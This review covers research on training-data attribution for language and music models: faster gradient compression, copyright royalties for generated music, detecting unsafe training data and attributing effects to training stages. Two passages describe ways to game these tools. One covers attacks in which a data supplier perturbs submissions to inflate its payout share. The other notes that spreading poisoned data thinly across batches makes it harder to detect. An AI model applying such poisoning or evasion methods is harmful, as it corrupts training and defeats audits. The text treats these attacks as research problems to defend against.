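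In *GRASS*, Hu and colleagues use two steps that require less computation. The first keeps only a subset of the gradient's entries, chosen either at random or by an optimization so that dot products between the shortened gradients agree with those between the full gradients. The second, a sparse projection, multiplies each remaining entry by a random sign and adds it to just one position in the output. For example, with an output of length two, the gradient (2, 0, 0, −1, 0, 3) becomes (5, 1) if the 2 and the 3 go to the first position with a plus sign and the −1 goes to the second with a minus sign. Per-example gradients often contain many zeros, which require no work.

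On the piano-music network, GraSS with a random subset compressed the gradients to 8,192 entries in 2.7 seconds, compared with 270 seconds for the fast projection in TRAK's own code. The LDS fell from 0.401 to 0.341. On ResNet-9, GraSS was about 200 times faster and the LDS fell only from 0.475 to 0.455. Choosing the subset by optimization made little difference on either network.

FactGraSS is a version of GraSS for linear layers, which hold most of a language model's parameters. For a single token (a word or part of a word), a linear layer's gradient is the product of two vectors, the layer's input and the gradient at its output. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the two vectors have 8,192 entries in total, while their product has 16.8 million. The gradient for a whole text is the sum of the gradients for its tokens.

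LoGRA, from *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2025), already used this structure by compressing the two vectors separately with small random matrices. FactGraSS instead keeps a subset of each vector, multiplies the subsets to form a small gradient, and applies the sparse projection to that. It projects last because sparse projection is slow on graphics processors when the output is very short. Using sparse projection directly in LoGRA made compression about six times slower on GPT-2. FactGraSS was about three and a half times faster than LoGRA at the largest size tested, with almost the same LDS (0.236 against 0.234).

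Hu and colleagues then ran both methods with Llama-3.1-8B on a billion tokens of web text. With 256 numbers per layer, FactGraSS compressed 72,218 tokens per second, 165% more than LoGRA's 27,292. The whole caching stage, which also computes and saves the gradients, was only 17% faster with FactGraSS, at 8,584 tokens per second against 7,307. By these figures, compression took only about a quarter of LoGRA's caching time, so even instant compression would have made the stage only slightly more than a third faster.

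The evidence that attribution works well on models this large is weak. Hu and colleagues discarded outliers such as error messages and then manually picked the most relevant texts from the top ten. Their main example matches the prompt "To improve data privacy" with a passage about jailed journalists that a keyword search could have found, because it mentions websites' privacy policies.

### dattri-LLM

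Computing gradients takes most of the time, so the group's next library, introduced in *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, September 2026), speeds up this stage as well. It can store a linear layer's gradient either as the full matrix or as the pairs of vectors that produce it. Both forms are exact, but which is more efficient depends on the text's length and how many gradients the user wants to compare.

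For a text of T tokens and a layer with Nᵢ inputs and Nₒ outputs, the pairs take T(Nᵢ + Nₒ) numbers and the matrix takes NᵢNₒ. With 4,096 inputs and outputs, the pairs therefore take less space for any text under 2,048 tokens. Comparing two texts through their pairs means comparing every token in one with every token in the other. For two batches of B₁ and B₂ texts, the approximate numbers of operations are

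pairs: B₁B₂T²(Nᵢ + Nₒ)

matrices: (B₁ + B₂)TNᵢNₒ + B₁B₂NᵢNₒ

Comparing two texts of 512 tokens takes about one eighth as many operations with the pairs as with the matrices. For two batches of 64 texts, the matrices need between one seventh and one eighth as many operations as the pairs, because the library builds each matrix once and reuses it in 64 comparisons. dattri-LLM estimates how much computation each form needs for each layer and operation, and chooses the one that needs less. In tests on texts of 32 to 2,048 tokens, this rule was never more than about 3% slower than the better fixed choice.

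The library also collects gradients while a model trains. The user wraps the existing training command in a short block of code, leaving the training code unchanged, and dattri-LLM records each layer's inputs and output gradients. This approach suits trajectory-based methods such as AdamW-influence and works with common training software, including the code that the Allen Institute for AI uses for its OLMo models.

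Liu and colleagues compared dattri-LLM with three other libraries: LogIX, which implements LoGRA; Kronfluence, which implements the K-FAC and EK-FAC approximations of the Hessian; and Bergson, a general library from 2026. They scored 512 training texts using Qwen models of up to 110 billion parameters on four H200 graphics processors. On average, dattri-LLM processed 3.2 times as many texts per second as the fastest of the other three. Only dattri-LLM ran K-FAC and EK-FAC on the 72- and 110-billion-parameter models.

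The average combines quite different comparisons. Kronfluence ran without compression, and Bergson used full-size Hessian factors, which accounts for part of their slowness. dattri-LLM was on average 3.8 times as fast as LogIX for K-FAC and EK-FAC when both used the same compression and batch sizes. For plain gradient dot products at 110 billion parameters, it processed 6.9 texts per second against Bergson's 4.9, a much smaller lead. In a separate test with a smaller model on a single processor, dattri-LLM was fastest in nine of twelve cases and within two seconds of the fastest in the other three.

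The 110-billion-parameter result shows that attribution is feasible on a model of that size, but it does not extend to a whole training run. At 6.9 texts of 512 tokens per second, the same four processors would take about nine years to process a trillion tokens.

Liu and colleagues tested accuracy on much smaller jobs. They trained three models for 16 steps on 512 short texts, then removed 50 of the texts one at a time and replayed the training. They measured the single-step removal effect, which here equals the effect of removing the text from the whole run with the data order fixed, because each text appeared only once. The table gives the average rank correlation over 64 test texts. A dash means the method ran out of memory or disk space.

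| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, all parameters | 0.845 | – | – |
| AdamW-influence, 8,192 entries per layer | 0.762 | 0.639 | 0.633 |
| AdamW-influence, 512 entries per layer | 0.680 | 0.526 | 0.437 |
| EK-FAC, uncompressed, dattri-LLM | 0.664 | 0.434 | 0.402 |
| MAGIC, Bergson | 0.833 | – | – |

AdamW-influence scored slightly higher than MAGIC on GPT-2 and took about 10% less time, but a gap of 0.012 from 50 removals is too small to show which is more accurate. Since MAGIC's derivative is exact, there is also little reason to expect AdamW-influence to beat it. The results show more clearly that AdamW-influence remains useful on larger models, where MAGIC would not fit on the single processor used. With 8,192 entries per layer, AdamW-influence scored all 64 test texts on the seven-billion-parameter model in under three minutes. Above seven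 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues measured speed and memory but not accuracy.

### Bergson and LoRIF

Bergson has advantages that the speed figures don't measure. It includes MAGIC and two other methods, SOURCE and TrackStar, which Liu and colleagues do not list among dattri-LLM's built-in methods. It also needed less memory for gradient dot products on the 110-billion-parameter model, using 354 gigabytes compared with dattri-LLM's 476. However, during training it can only record gradients, while dattri-LLM can also use them to change the next update. All these comparisons come from dattri-LLM's developers.

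*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, the time spent reading stored gradients from disk. A developer who audits a model will ask many questions about the same training data, and each one requires reading all the stored gradients. In one GPT-2 test with LoGRA, this reading took 96% of the time. LoRIF approximates each compressed gradient matrix as the product of two vectors and stores only the vectors, so a 64-by-64 matrix takes 128 numbers instead of 4,096. LoRIF also approximates the inverse Hessian using only the most important directions, so it can start from much larger matrices than LoGRA can handle.

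For OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF reduced storage from 1,639 to 81 gibibytes with a small loss of quality. Using 647 gibibytes, it scored 1.8 times as high as LoGRA on a test of how much more likely the chosen output becomes after the model trains for one more step on the top-ranked examples. Li and colleagues also ran LoRIF on a 70-billion-parameter model with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, compared with 512 texts in dattri-LLM's speed test. Their only check against individual removals used GPT-2, where LoRIF's correlation was 0.397 and LoGRA's was 0.365.

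LoRIF still has to compute every training gradient once. dattri-LLM speeds up that stage, so the two could work together. Li and colleagues write that other compression methods, including GraSS, could use their storage format.

The release status of dattri-LLM is less clear than that of dattri. Liu and colleagues link to a public code repository in their abstract, but write elsewhere in the paper that they will officially release the code once the paper is accepted.

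## Uses in paying for data, auditing models and choosing training examples

In *Data Attribution* (2025), a talk at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Ma argued that training data is increasingly important to both the performance and the safety of AI models, and he presented attribution as a route to trustworthy AI. He named three uses: explaining a model's outputs through training examples, detecting unsafe data and compensating copyright holders. His group has also used attribution to choose training data.

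These uses require very different levels of accuracy. A developer choosing data benefits from any ranking that is better than chance, and an auditor mainly needs the harmful examples to rank near the top. A royalty scheme pays contributors according to their scores, so each contributor's score has to be accurate.

### Royalties for generated music

When someone uploads a video containing a copyrighted song, YouTube's Content ID system recognises the recording and can send the video's revenue to the song's owner. An AI-generated song usually contains no existing recording to recognise. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) propose in *Computational Copyright* that copyright owners be paid according to how much their work influenced the generated song. Deng and Ma wrote the original proposal, and the experiments described here come from a December 2025 revision by a larger team.

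Under the proposal, a platform pools its income from subscriptions, licences and advertising. For each generated piece, it estimates how much less likely the model would be to produce that piece if it had trained without a given track. It multiplies this estimate by a measure of the piece's use, such as its number of streams, and divides the money accordingly.

The model writes music one event at a time, where an event is something like a note or a pause. The logarithm of a passage's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its events, so a track's influence on a passage is exactly the sum of its influences on those events:

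I(track, passage) = I(track, event 1) + … + I(track, event n)

A filmmaker who uses eight bars of a generated song would therefore owe money only for those eight bars. Attribution can be divided this way among parts of the output, but the effects of several training tracks still can't be reliably added together.

Deng and colleagues compare three ways to divide the money among the K most influential tracks. Suppose a piece earns $12 and the top three tracks have scores of 5, 4 and 3. An equal split pays each $4, and a proportional split pays $5, $4 and $3. A split by rank, with weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, pays $6.55, $3.27 and $2.18.

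To test the scores, Deng and colleagues used one model trained on 5,000 excerpts of piano music, mostly classical, and another fine-tuned on 28,000 excerpts from pop songs. On a version of the LDS, LoGRA's rank correlation with retraining was 0.354 for the piano model and 0.410 for the pop model, compared with 0.301 and 0.366 for TRAK. They conclude that attribution is a viable substitute for retraining.

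That assessment is too generous for a payment system. A correlation of 0.41 is a real signal but leaves most of the variation unexplained. The test also measures sums over random subsets, whereas a payout depends on which individual tracks reach the top K. Both models generate music as symbols, while services such as Suno appear to generate audio directly.

The comparison with musical similarity is more convincing. On the pop songs, three software measures of similarity correlated only weakly with the results of retraining (0.014 to 0.068). The most influential tracks did resemble the generated music more than average, but so did some tracks with strongly negative influence. Ratings by 15 students in a listening test showed a similar pattern. Deng and colleagues then removed tracks with high influence and low similarity and retrained the model. Its perplexity on a generated piece, which measures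 how poorly it predicts the piece, rose significantly. The removed tracks had helped the model even though they didn't sound like the piece, so paying by resemblance would miss their creators.

The choice of K and payout rule greatly affects how royalties are divided. The table gives the share that goes to the best-paid 1% of training excerpts in a simulation with 500 generated pop pieces.

| Payout rule | K = 1 | K = 10 | K = 100 | K = 500 |
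|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 59.6% | 13.0% | 4.3% | 2.6% |
| Proportional to score | 59.6% | 14.7% | 5.1% | 3.2% |
| By rank | 59.6% | 22.7% | 13.7% | 10.8% |

The proportional rule stays close to the equal split, which suggests that most of the top 500 scores are similar in size. If so, small errors could easily change their order, which determines who gets paid most under the rank rule.

The influence formula estimates what a model would have done without a track, which gives no reason to prefer one cell of this table over another. A fair price also depends on how much of the income should go to training data and on how to treat tracks with negative scores. If two musicians have near-identical recordings, each recording can have a leave-one-out effect near zero, yet few people would think that both musicians deserve nothing.

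Influence scores don't determine who is legally entitled to payment. Deng and colleagues explain that a US infringement claim traditionally requires both access to the original and substantial similarity to it. Influence might help to show access, but it can't establish similarity, and a court could still find fair use. The $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and book authors in 2025 centred on pirated books, and an influence score can't show how a company obtained a book.

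### Manipulating the payouts

Paying by score also gives people a reason to inflate their scores. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) studied a payment rule from Deng and Ma's original proposal, in which the 100 most influential training examples for each test item earn a fixed amount. In the paper's scenario, the developer periodically retrains on mostly the same data plus some new contributions, and one supplier makes small changes to real examples before submitting them.

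This supplier can't see the model's weights, the other suppliers' data or anyone's scores. For one of the two attacks, the supplier must know what kind of data the developer uses and how it trains the model. For the other, the supplier only needs to query the current model, as any customer of a public AI service can. The table shows what the query-only attack achieved.

| Data and model | Attribution method | Share before | Share after | Ratio |
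|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, logistic regression | Influence function | 0.98% | 6.31% | 6.4 |
| MNIST digits, convolutional network | TRAK | 1.12% | 6.68% | 6.0 |
| Small digit images, neural network | Data Shapley | 1.12% | 2.18% | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, ResNet-18 | TRAK | 0.95% | 1.76% | 1.9 |
| Shakespeare, nanoGPT | TRAK | 0.35% | 0.92% | 2.6 |

In the MNIST settings, an attacker who supplied about 1% of the data received more than 6% of the money. The number of paid places is fixed, so honest suppliers lost whatever the attacker gained. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect on the attacker's share with the digits. With the photographs, they raised it from 0.95% to 1.25%, so part of the gain there may have little to do with the attack's design.

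The attacks exploit the fact that unusual examples tend to have long gradients, which usually give them a large influence. Wang and colleagues also prove, for influence functions under standard conditions, that changing one of n training examples shifts the scores on the retrained model by an amount of order 1/n, so an example that scores well on the current model will probably score well on the next one.

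The experiments used small models, and Wang and colleagues leave defences to later work. Even so, a platform that pays contributors according to influence scores would need to check their data without relying on those scores. With a flat fee per track, contributors would have no score to inflate, but they would be rewarded for uploading more tracks.

### Finding unsafe training data

Companies usually screen training data with moderation classifiers such as WildGuard. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (2025), Pan, Shi and colleagues, with Ma as senior author, argue that these classifiers take a lot of computation to train and recognise only predefined categories of harm. Attribution instead needs only a small set of examples of the unwanted behaviour. It compares each training example with that set, using gradients or the model's internal activations,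 and ranks the closest matches first.

The 2026 version of the paper, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, identifies a weakness in this comparison. Only some of the words in an unsafe text make it unsafe, and the rest also occur in harmless texts. A text's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so if only five of fifty tokens make the text unsafe, the other forty-five can dominate the comparison. The revised method reduces the contribution of neutral tokens in both the training examples and the unsafe targets. It outperformed the leading methods, most of them classifiers, at filtering out jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and detecting gender bias.

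In the DATE-LM benchmark, by contrast, WildGuard beat the gradient methods, especially when the data contained safe look-alikes. Those methods compared whole texts, including neutral words. In a follow-up experiment, Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 examples each method ranked as most unsafe and retrained the model. Without look-alikes in the data, filtering with LESS improved safety more than filtering with WildGuard. Attribution may therefore find the examples that most reduce a model's safety even when it is worse at telling unsafe text from safe text. Jiao and colleagues did not report this experiment for data with look-alikes.

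Researchers outside Ma's group have found similar problems. Coalson, Bae and colleagues report in *IF-GUIDE* that standard influence functions are ineffective at finding the training records behind toxic output. Their remedy also operates on individual tokens, which supports the diagnosis that whole-text comparisons are too noisy.

A harder objection is that influence functions may be unnecessary. *Concept Influence*, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes tests on Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese open-weight model. The researchers fine-tuned it on four datasets that can make a model broadly malicious, including bad medical advice and insecure code, and then filtered the data with four attribution methods. Approximations that need less computation often did about as well as influence functions. The researchers' own method, which uses interpretability tools that represent what a model has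 learned as concepts, worked best.

### Responsibility across stages of training

Developers usually build a model in stages, such as pretraining on general text followed by fine-tuning on narrower data. An auditor may care less about a single bad example than about which stage introduced a problem. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define a stage's effect as the difference between the final model's performance and the performance it would have had without that stage's updates:

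τ = γ(θ_K) − γ(θ_K without stage S)

Here γ measures performance, such as the log-probability of a correct answer, and θ_K is the final parameters after K steps. Ma is a co-author.

To estimate τ without retraining, Zhang and colleagues first calculate the effect of skipping a single training step. Skipping it would leave the parameters at their previous values, and the training log gives the exact difference. They carry this difference through every later step with a matrix built from the Hessian, the learning rate, the momentum (a running average of past gradients) and the weight decay. Adding up the results for all the steps in a stage gives the stage's effect on the final parameters. The score is the dot product of this effect with the gradient of γ, so the effect can be reused for any number of test questions. The method resembles AdamW-influence but omits AdamW's second moment.

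Zhang and colleagues trained models in three stages on different data, then retrained them, skipping each stage in turn. The table gives the correlation between the estimated and actual effects.

| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising blond hair in photographs | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Detecting toxic comments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Classifying chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

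They also looked for when in training a model learned a shortcut. In the photographs, hair colour correlates with gender, so a model can learn to rely on gender when predicting hair colour. They divided training into ten stages and scored each stage's effect on predicting gender. Consistent with the scores, skipping the two stages with the strongest positive effect lowered the log-likelihood of the gender label by 0.113, and skipping the stage with the strongest negative effect raised it by 0.086.

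The method becomes less reliable the further back a stage lies. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness and stability conditions, the error is at most

½ C D² exp(2ηΛ(K − t₀))

where C depends on the curvature of the loss and of γ, D is the total size of the changes the stage made, η is the highest learning rate, Λ measures how unstable training is, and t₀ is the stage's first step. The bound grows with the square of the stage's size and exponentially with the number of steps from its start to the end of training. This is awkward because pretraining is both the earliest stage and usually by far the longest. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the method can work on large models.

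A saboteur could also make poisoned data harder to detect by spreading it out. When the researchers spread poisoned images evenly across all the training batches, the scores separated poisoned batches from clean ones less well than when the poison was concentrated in a few. Blame also depends on more than a stage's effect, including what the people who ran that stage knew and could have prevented.

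### What an outside auditor would need

All of these uses require more than access to a model's answers. To search for unsafe training examples, an auditor needs the weights of at least one checkpoint, the training data and some examples of the unsafe behaviour. The training data must be complete, because the auditor can't score an example that the developer withholds.

Attributing behaviour to stages requires much more: the parameters and optimizer state at every step, the batches in order, and settings such as the learning rate. For a model with eight billion parameters, saving the parameters at 1,000 steps would take 16 terabytes, not counting the optimizer state. Developers who haven't kept these records can't recreate them exactly without repeating the run. Zhang and colleagues suggest reconstructing the training path from major checkpoints, which would add another approximation. In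 the music paper, Deng and colleagues argue that regulators would have to require this kind of internal access for royalties too.

### Looking ahead when choosing examples

Choosing training data is the easiest use to put into practice because the developer already has all of these records. The obvious test is whether the resulting model is better. On the DATE-LM benchmark, LESS did no better than random selection.

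In their study of trajectory-based attribution, Deng and colleagues propose a rule that chooses examples during training. At step t, it draws a batch of candidates, scores each one and trains only on those with the highest scores. The score for candidate z is

s(z) = ∇ℓ(θ_t)ᵀ θ̇_{t+K+1}(z)

where ℓ is the loss on validation data and θ̇ is the estimated shift in the parameters, K steps later, from leaving z out of step t. AdamW-influence supplies this estimate. A high score means that leaving z out would probably raise the validation loss. With K = 0, the rule considers only the immediate effect. At the other extreme, K covers the rest of the run, which in practice means training once, scoring everything afterwards and retraining on the selected examples.

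Deng and colleagues tested the rule on two small digit classifiers and on Llama 3.2-1B with two fine-tuning datasets. In all four settings, choosing examples during training with a K between 2 and 10 worked at least as well as scoring them after a complete run. It also worked better than the same procedure based on SGD-influence, so the more faithful formula led to better choices.

They then varied K on one of the digit classifiers. The best value was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. A larger K captures more of an example's later effects but also adds more error from the straight-line approximation. That error builds up more slowly at a lower learning rate, so K can be larger before the error outweighs the extra information.

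This explanation fits the rest of their error analysis, but the evidence for the exact numbers is limited because they tried only four values of K on one small network. The largest value was 25, so the best K at the lowest learning rate may be higher.

### Different examples for different layers

In *Dr. Post-Training* (2026), Hu, Liu and colleagues, including Ma, proposed selecting training examples separately for each layer of the network. At each step, they score each example by the dot product of its gradient with the gradient on a small set of target data, and drop the lowest-scoring examples. Ordinary selection adds up an example's scores from all layers and makes one choice for the whole network.

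Suppose a network has two layers, and each can be updated with only one of two examples. Example A scores 5 in the first layer and −1 in the second, while example B scores 1 and 2. Ordinary selection uses A for both layers, for a total of 4. Layer-wise selection uses A for the first layer and B for the second, for a total of 7. Choosing separately for each layer can never give a lower total than choosing one example for both, but the total doesn't account for how the layers interact.

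Liu and colleagues reproduced the method in dattri-LLM with a few lines of code. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, to improve its summaries of chat conversations. Layer-wise selection and ordinary selection both dropped half of each batch. Perplexity on the target task was 6.31 after training on all the data and 5.11 with layer-wise selection. With LoRA fine-tuning, it was 6.31 and 4.87. Ordinary selection gave a perplexity between the two in both cases. All results are averages over three random seeds.

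A drop of 19% is substantial, but the comparison favours selection. Training on all the data made target perplexity drift upwards as the model overfitted to the general instructions, so stopping earlier would have given a stronger baseline. Selection also used target examples, which the baseline did not. Liu and colleagues did not test dropping a random half of each batch, or choosing examples by activation similarity, a method that beat LESS on DATE-LM.

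### Data that the model produces itself

All these methods assume that the candidates exist before the model sees them. In online reinforcement learning, a model learns from the results of its own actions, so each record affects both the model and the data it collects next. Removing one early record could change everything that follows, and a leave-one-out effect would have to include all those changes. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025), by Hu, Wu and colleagues including Ma, avoids this problem by attributing locally, to recent records instead of the whole history. Deng and colleagues leave open whether the errors of AdamW-influence follow the same pattern in reinforcement learning.
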